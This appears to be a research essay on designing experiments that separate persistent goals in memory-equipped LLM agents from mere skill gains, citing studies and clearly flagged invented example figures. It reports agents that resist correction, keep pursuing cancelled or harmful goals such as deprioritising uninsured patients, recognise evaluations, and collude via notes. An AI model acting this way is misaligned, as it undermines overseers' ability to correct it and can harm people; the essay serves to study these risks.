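Stored history can make an agent hard to correct even if it has no tendency to resist correction. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that summarizing recent events that should change an agent's course, such as tool failures or a revised goal, can weaken or distort their effect. In the sycophancy benchmark, when users took a claim back in conversation, MiniMax-M3's later reliance on it on Hermes-Agent fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete its note reduced reliance to 30.3%, and telling it to treat all notes as unverified reduced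 it to 27.8%. A correction therefore seems to work better when it reaches the stored record.

An agent can also get a low drift score by sticking to a harmful goal. In the emergency-room test, Menon and colleagues told agents to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition. Messages reported deaths in the queue, and critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. To get a perfect score, an agent would have had to keep a critically ill uninsured patient waiting behind an insured one with a minor complaint.

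## Experiments that could separate goal persistence from competence

Most experiments on agent memory could have detected a competence gain, and several could have detected goal drift. Few could have detected a persistent goal, usually because the researchers kept giving the agent the same goal or didn't test an agent without memory for comparison.

| Study | Who supplied the goal | Was there a no-memory condition? | What it measured | What it could detect |
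|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | Researchers, in starting memories | Only in interviews | Believability of answers | Competence gain |
| Infected Smallville | Researchers, in starting memories | No | Plans and attendance | Goal persistence, over one day |
| MemGPT | Researchers | Yes, with a summary instead | Recall and lookups | Competence gain |
| Reflexion | Researchers, at every attempt | Yes | Tasks solved | Competence gain |
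| Voyager | Researchers (aim), GPT-4 (tasks) | Partly: no library, but task lists | Items and tools obtained | Competence gain |
| Szeider | The agent | No | Kind of activity | Self-directed project |
| Cloos and colleagues | The agent, then researchers in later tests | In the later tests | Activities, then test scores | Self-directed project; competence gain |
| AI Village's free weeks | Agents, when asked to choose | No | Activity logs | Self-directed project; goal persistence |
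| PushBench | Researchers | Yes | Items a checker accepted | Competence gain; persistence without interruptions |
| Vending-Bench | Researchers | No | Money earned, activity logs | Goal drift |
| Arike and colleagues | Researchers | In one test, which emptied the history | Share invested in line with the goal | Goal drift |
| Menon and colleagues | Researchers | No | Share invested in line with the goal | Goal drift; persistence of a replaced goal |
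| Shao and colleagues | Researchers | Yes | Harmful choices | Goal drift or a copied habit |

None of these studies withdrew a goal, gave the agent something else to do, and compared agents with and without a memory store.

Experiments on memory need conditions in which persistent goals and better skills predict different behaviour. Without such conditions, more experiments wouldn't separate the two explanations. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) gives an example from psychology. Dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, psychologists thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered, but passivity might instead be the default, which animals overcome by learning that they can end the shocks. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock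 experiment. Researchers could tell them apart only by silencing a brain region in rats, an experiment for which the theories predicted different results.

### Removing memory partway through

In the simplest experiment, researchers let an agent start work on a goal, then clear its memory store and context window while an identical copy keeps both. If the cleared agent still pursues the goal, the goal must come from the prompt, the harness or the weights. The researchers have to do this during the run, not just before an interview as in Smallville.

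An agent without notes may stop working on a task only because it lacks information. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) distinguishes tasks that require memory from tasks that can be done without it. An agent can't "book my usual airline" without a memory of which airline that is, but it can book the right meeting room if a tool lists the correct one. A test of goals should use the second kind of task, so that an agent without notes can still continue if it has a reason to.

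The researchers should also replace the deleted notes with irrelevant ones, in case any extra text changes behaviour. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) used a memory about a houseplant for this purpose, and the memory had no detectable effect on which news outlets six models cited. Memories about the user's politics or distrust of the media did affect the citations.

Deleting selected notes is more informative, but researchers need several tests to interpret the results. When Cloos and colleagues erased one agent's notes on throwing blocks while jumping, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the island's highest point. In another test, the same edit led the agent to get more objects up there, probably because it went back to placing them by hand. With only the first test, researchers might have concluded that the agent was trying less hard.

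Clearing the memory store can't remove a goal trained into the weights. *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access* (2026) scored factual recall and goal persistence separately in two small, old models, GPT-2 and TinyLlama. Searching a text store worked better for recalling facts, but training selected memories into the weights worked better for keeping a user's goal despite distractions and contrary requests.

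### Storing the goal and the facts separately

A second design splits the notes into a goal record and a fact record. For the choir's agent, the goal record could be "Check that all 120 addresses are correct", and the fact record could be "The postcodes in the old file are unreliable; the membership forms are accurate." The fact record shouldn't include that forty addresses are done, because that would imply an unfinished job.

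The researchers then give different copies of the agent both records, one of them or neither. They also vary the prompt. In half the runs it doesn't mention addresses and asks for a newsletter, and in the other half it asks for the address check again. These figures are invented:

| Records in the store | Goal withdrawn: agent resumes the check | Goal restated: agent completes the check |
|---|---|---|
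| Goal and facts | 70% | 82% |
| Goal only | 66% | 56% |
| Facts only | 8% | 80% |
| Neither | 6% | 55% |

To find the average effect of a record, we compare the rows that differ only in that record:

effect of the goal record on resuming = ((70 − 8) + (66 − 6)) / 2 = 61 points

effect of the fact record on success = ((82 − 56) + (80 − 55)) / 2 = 25.5 points

The facts barely affect whether the agent resumes (3 points), and the goal record barely affects success once someone has restated the goal (1.5 points). In this example, the store's goal record preserves the goal, and its facts improve performance. A study that compared only the top and bottom rows would have found differences of 64 and 27 points, but couldn't have shown which record caused them.

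What the experiment tests also depends on how the researchers withdraw the goal. If the prompt doesn't mention the check, resuming it may be a sensible guess about what the secretary wants. A newsletter request tests whether the old goal survives a competing task. An explicit cancellation tests whether the agent will stop pursuing the goal, provided it has noticed the cancellation. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) had users add to, revise or retract their requests while agents were working on websites. Even capable agents often continued on outdated assumptions, so continuing after a cancellation may only mean that the agent failed to update its assumptions.

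*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) contains the closest published test of separate records. It studies agents that store an intention and act on it when the time comes. With Claude Haiku 4.5, discarding unfinished intentions whenever a new event arrived lowered the score for correct actions by about 2 points. Replacing the evidence linked to each intention with an equal amount of recent evidence lowered the score by more than 8 points and more than doubled the false alarm rate.

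The facts therefore mattered more than the stored goals for giving the right help. But an agent that lost an intention could perhaps form it again from the evidence. The score also doesn't measure whether agents returned to work nobody was asking for.

### Moving the memory to another model

An agent may keep returning to a project because of its notes or because of a habit of the model. Researchers can test this by giving the notes to a different model. For example, they could give o3's notes on its NASA bot to a Claude model that has never chosen such a project. If the Claude model keeps working on the bot, the aim came from the notes. If it starts one of its usual projects instead, the aim probably depended on o3.

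Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, swapped memories between agents running on the same model. Fifty agents with written personas socialised without a task. In a separate run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, then swapped its memory with those of ordinary agents. Over 20 pairs, the swap moved an agent's personality test results about 60% of the way towards those of the agent whose memory it received. Swapping the personas had nearly the same effect.

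The effect also appeared in live behaviour, where an agent restarted with another agent's memory and conversation history behaved like the other agent from its next turn. This is good evidence that memory can transfer a way of behaving, but every pair involved the same authoritarian agent, and the researchers didn't measure whether any project transferred with the memory.

Experiments that move notes between different models need further controls, because the new model may misread them. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) compares a model reading its predecessor's notes with the same model reading notes it wrote itself. Some models also write more persuasive notes. In *More than Independent* (2026), a study of collusion between agents, notes rewritten by Gemma had the most influence on every model. After accounting for this, the researchers found that models on average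 responded no more to their own notes than to others'. An experiment should therefore give each model's notes to every model it tests.

### Obedience to a note, or a goal of the agent's own

The 61-point effect in the invented example would show that a stored sentence brings the agent back to the address check, but not why. The agent might be treating the sentence as an instruction, as its training encourages.

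Agents' own notes often read like instructions. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), models wrote notes after ordinary interactions, and most described standing preferences rather than a single episode. Of the notes on being rigorous, about 92% contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work. An agent that later follows such a rule might be obeying it as it would obey a user.

Researchers could give otherwise identical agents the same note with one of three labels, each naming a different source for the goal. They would also remove any standing instruction to finish what is in the notes. Comparing the agent that wrote the note with a fresh copy that reads it doesn't help, because the two are the same system if the weights are fixed and the context window is empty. Any difference has to come from the text, so the experiment varies the text.

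| If the agent | "The user asked for this" | "You chose this yourself" | "Another agent chose this for itself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the user | Resumes | Does not resume | Does not resume |
| Follows any note | Resumes | Resumes | Resumes |
| Gives special weight to its own choices | May resume | Resumes | Does not resume |

Two papers give reasons to expect the label to matter. According to *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), people who feel responsible for a failing investment tend to keep putting money into it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it themselves.

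But a model may mistake another agent's goal for its own. In *Mine or Yours?* (2026), researchers connected one agent directly to another's internal memory. With the connection, the first agent claimed the second's assigned priority as its own in about 49% of answers; without it, the agent never did. One agent rewrote its reasons for an earlier choice to fit the other's priority. Text notes may cause less confusion than a direct connection, but researchers should check that the agent can report whose goal the note describes.

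Asking the agent whether it wants to finish the work is a weaker test. Arike and colleagues found that agents' stated goals generally matched their behaviour, but in *XYEval* (2026), agents often presented a user's misleading suggestion as their own idea. They used phrases such as "I think" around the suggested ideas more than twice as often as in runs without a suggestion.

Even an agent that resumes only when the note says "you chose this yourself" might be guessing that users like agents to finish what they start. To control for this, experimenters could also tell the agent that nobody needs the result and that it is free to do something else. If it still returned to the addresses, and took time away from a task it could get credit for, obedience would be a much less plausible explanation. Returning after the secretary had told it to stop would be even stronger evidence, and would also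 be a safety problem.

### Making the goal worthless or already achieved

Psychologists test whether an action depends on its outcome with a procedure called outcome devaluation. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter makes the food worthless to the rat, for example by letting it eat until it is full, and then offers the lever again. Pressing delivers no food during this test, so the rat can't learn anything new from the result. The rat should stop pressing if it was doing so to get food, but continue if it was pressing out of habit, because then the lever itself triggers the action.

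Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment that found the same difference in people. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy people did. After the experimenters said that some rewards were now worthless, the patients more often kept responding for them. It is unresolved whether this comes from strong habits or from weak knowledge of which action earns which reward.

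Schulz and Scheuber propose a version of the devaluation test for AI agents. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and another at length to earn rewards. They would then make a reward worthless, either silently in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback. They would also ask each copy which action earns which reward, since an agent that has forgotten this can't adjust. They report no results.

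The researchers could tell the choir's agent that the choir has closed and will delete the address list tomorrow, or that someone has already checked all 120 addresses. An agent that wants the addresses to be correct should stop in both cases, while one that is copying a routine from its notes might carry on. An agent that enjoys the activity for its own sake, if there is such a thing, might also continue. This test can't distinguish obedience from a goal of the agent's own, because an obedient agent should stop too.

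A test of goal persistence must ensure that the agent sees the information that should change its behavior. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents inherited a memory containing an outdated constraint and could make only a limited number of checks. They followed the old constraint in 116 of 150 episodes. But they followed the newer record in all 32 episodes where their checks turned it up, so most of the apparent persistence came from not finding that record.

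Agents can also pursue objects associated with a goal when those objects are useless. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through simple mazes, some of which had a door that needed a key. When they removed the door, the agent still collected the key in 17% of runs. It had no memory of earlier mazes, so a stored habit can't explain this. Repeating a memory experiment without the memory store would show how much useless activity to expect before attributing any to the notes.

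### Blocking the usual means

Removing the old file would help show whether the choir's agent adapts or repeats a routine, provided the agent can find the membership forms.

*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changed the commands that agents used and counted how often they called ones that no longer worked. These are the averages per task:

| Model | Without persistent memory | With persistent memory |
|---|---|---|
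| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 2.05 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 2.76 |

Memory therefore made two of these models more flexible and one slightly less. But a low count of outdated calls isn't always a good sign. When faced with several difficulties at once, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer outdated calls because they ended the episode early.

If the choir's agent stops when the file disappears, it may not have thought of the forms. The researchers could give another copy the same notes and ask it to find a second source of addresses. If that copy usually succeeds, the first one probably didn't stop for lack of skill.

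### Measuring goal-directedness apart from skill

An agent with better notes may keep going longer than another only because it succeeds more often. PushBench reduced this problem by making each item easy. Researchers could also choose pairs of agents that perform equally well when someone restates the goal, then compare how often each agent returns to the goal without a reminder.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, adjust for skill with a formula. They define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities towards a given goal:

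goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score if it used its full ability − random score)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives slightly different readings each time. To take invented heights, suppose random choices produce a 15 cm tower, the model builds one of 17 cm, and it could have reached 19 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) / (19 − 15) = 0.5.

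To estimate the 19 cm, the researchers first give the model only the job of measuring blocks, and they record its errors. They then simulate which blocks it would choose if it measured as carefully during the whole task. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from early 2025, came closest. The models ranked similarly across tasks, including one in which a tower collapsed and the model could choose whether to rebuild it.

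Everitt and colleagues' formula could help memory experiments separate goal-directedness from ability. Suppose stored notes raise the tallest tower a model could build to 20 cm and the tower it actually builds to 17.5 cm. With a baseline of 15 cm, its goal-directedness is still (17.5 − 15) / (20 − 15) = 0.5, so the notes have improved its performance without making it use a larger share of its ability. But they measured only goals stated in the prompt, within one run. The method also assumes that a model does its best on the small task used to measure its ability, which is plausible but hard to check.

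Another way to control for skill is to set a task that no model can complete. *Value Leakage* (2026) told models to send money with a payment tool that always failed, and counted their attempts before they gave up, excluding refusals. Since skill could not make the payment work, differences between recipients were more likely to reflect effort. With GPT-5.5, a recipient that the model chose itself ranked only ninth of 15, so the model did not put the most effort into a goal it had chosen.

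*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapted a game in which players fill nets with animals and can abandon one net for another. The researchers measured bias towards continuing as how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to continue. An ideal player would have a bias of zero. Qwen3 32B had a bias similar to people's but completed fewer nets than they did. An agent can therefore be about as persistent as people but less successful, at least within a single game.

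Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent's goal, because an agent may fail from lack of ability or behave well for reasons unrelated to the goal it was assigned. They also examined the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the goal's location, and some of the model's planned moves. Applied to agents with memory, the same method could show whether an old goal is still active while the model writes a newsletter. Nobody has yet tested this with a goal from an earlier episode.

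### Sample size, suspicion and the harness

Many of the studies here are too small for these comparisons. Menon and colleagues ran each trading condition ten times, and Cloos and colleagues tested each edited memory in five runs per goal. With ten runs in each cell of the invented example, the margin of error would be roughly 23 points either way for the 61-point effect and 28 for the 25.5-point effect, so the larger effect would be clear but the smaller one could be due to chance. With 100 runs per cell, or 800 in all, the margins would fall to about 7 and 9 points.

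The controls for obedience need even more runs, because the differences may be small. If changing the label on a note lowered resumption from 70% to 60%, researchers would need about 350 runs with each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance threshold. They would also need varied tasks, since hundreds of runs with the same address list mostly show how an agent treats that list. *The Memory Trust Gap* deals with this by grouping its 300 scenarios into families that share a template and using the family as the unit when calculating uncertainty.

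Agents may also guess what the experiment is about. One of Szeider's Claude Opus agents described itself as "simultaneously the experiment and the experimenter", and Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending test. An unfinished job in an otherwise empty memory store strongly suggests that someone wants to see whether the agent will finish it. Placing the note about the job among ordinary records would make the test less obvious.

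Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking models from other companies, before an experiment, to predict its result from the text the agent will see. When they tried this on a published study of anxiety in GPT-4, three such models predicted both the rise in its questionnaire scores after traumatic stories and the fall after relaxation exercises. The scores therefore couldn't show whether GPT-4 had an anxiety-like state or was only continuing the text plausibly. Similarly, if outside models predict that an agent will return to its addresses, the agent may only be continuing the text plausibly when it does so. None of the 43 studies that Schulz and Scheuber reviewed had ruled out this explanation for a model trained on text.

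Finally, the harness can produce persistence by itself. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests agents with and without pressure from the harness to continue. In one condition, the agent gets only the task, and the run ends when the agent stops. In the other, the harness keeps its standing instructions to complete work, adds a sentence telling the agent to see the task through, and sends the agent back to work up to six times if it stops early. Each message that sends it back is labeled as not coming from the user, so the agent has less reason to think that a person is insisting.

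A memory experiment could keep the separate goal and fact records and run agents with the harness's restarts turned on or off. If agents with the goal record return to the address check only when the harness keeps restarting them, their persistence depends on both the record and the restarts. If they also return to it in runs that end when the agent stops, the stored goal affects their behavior without restarts, though the experiment would still need the control for obedience.
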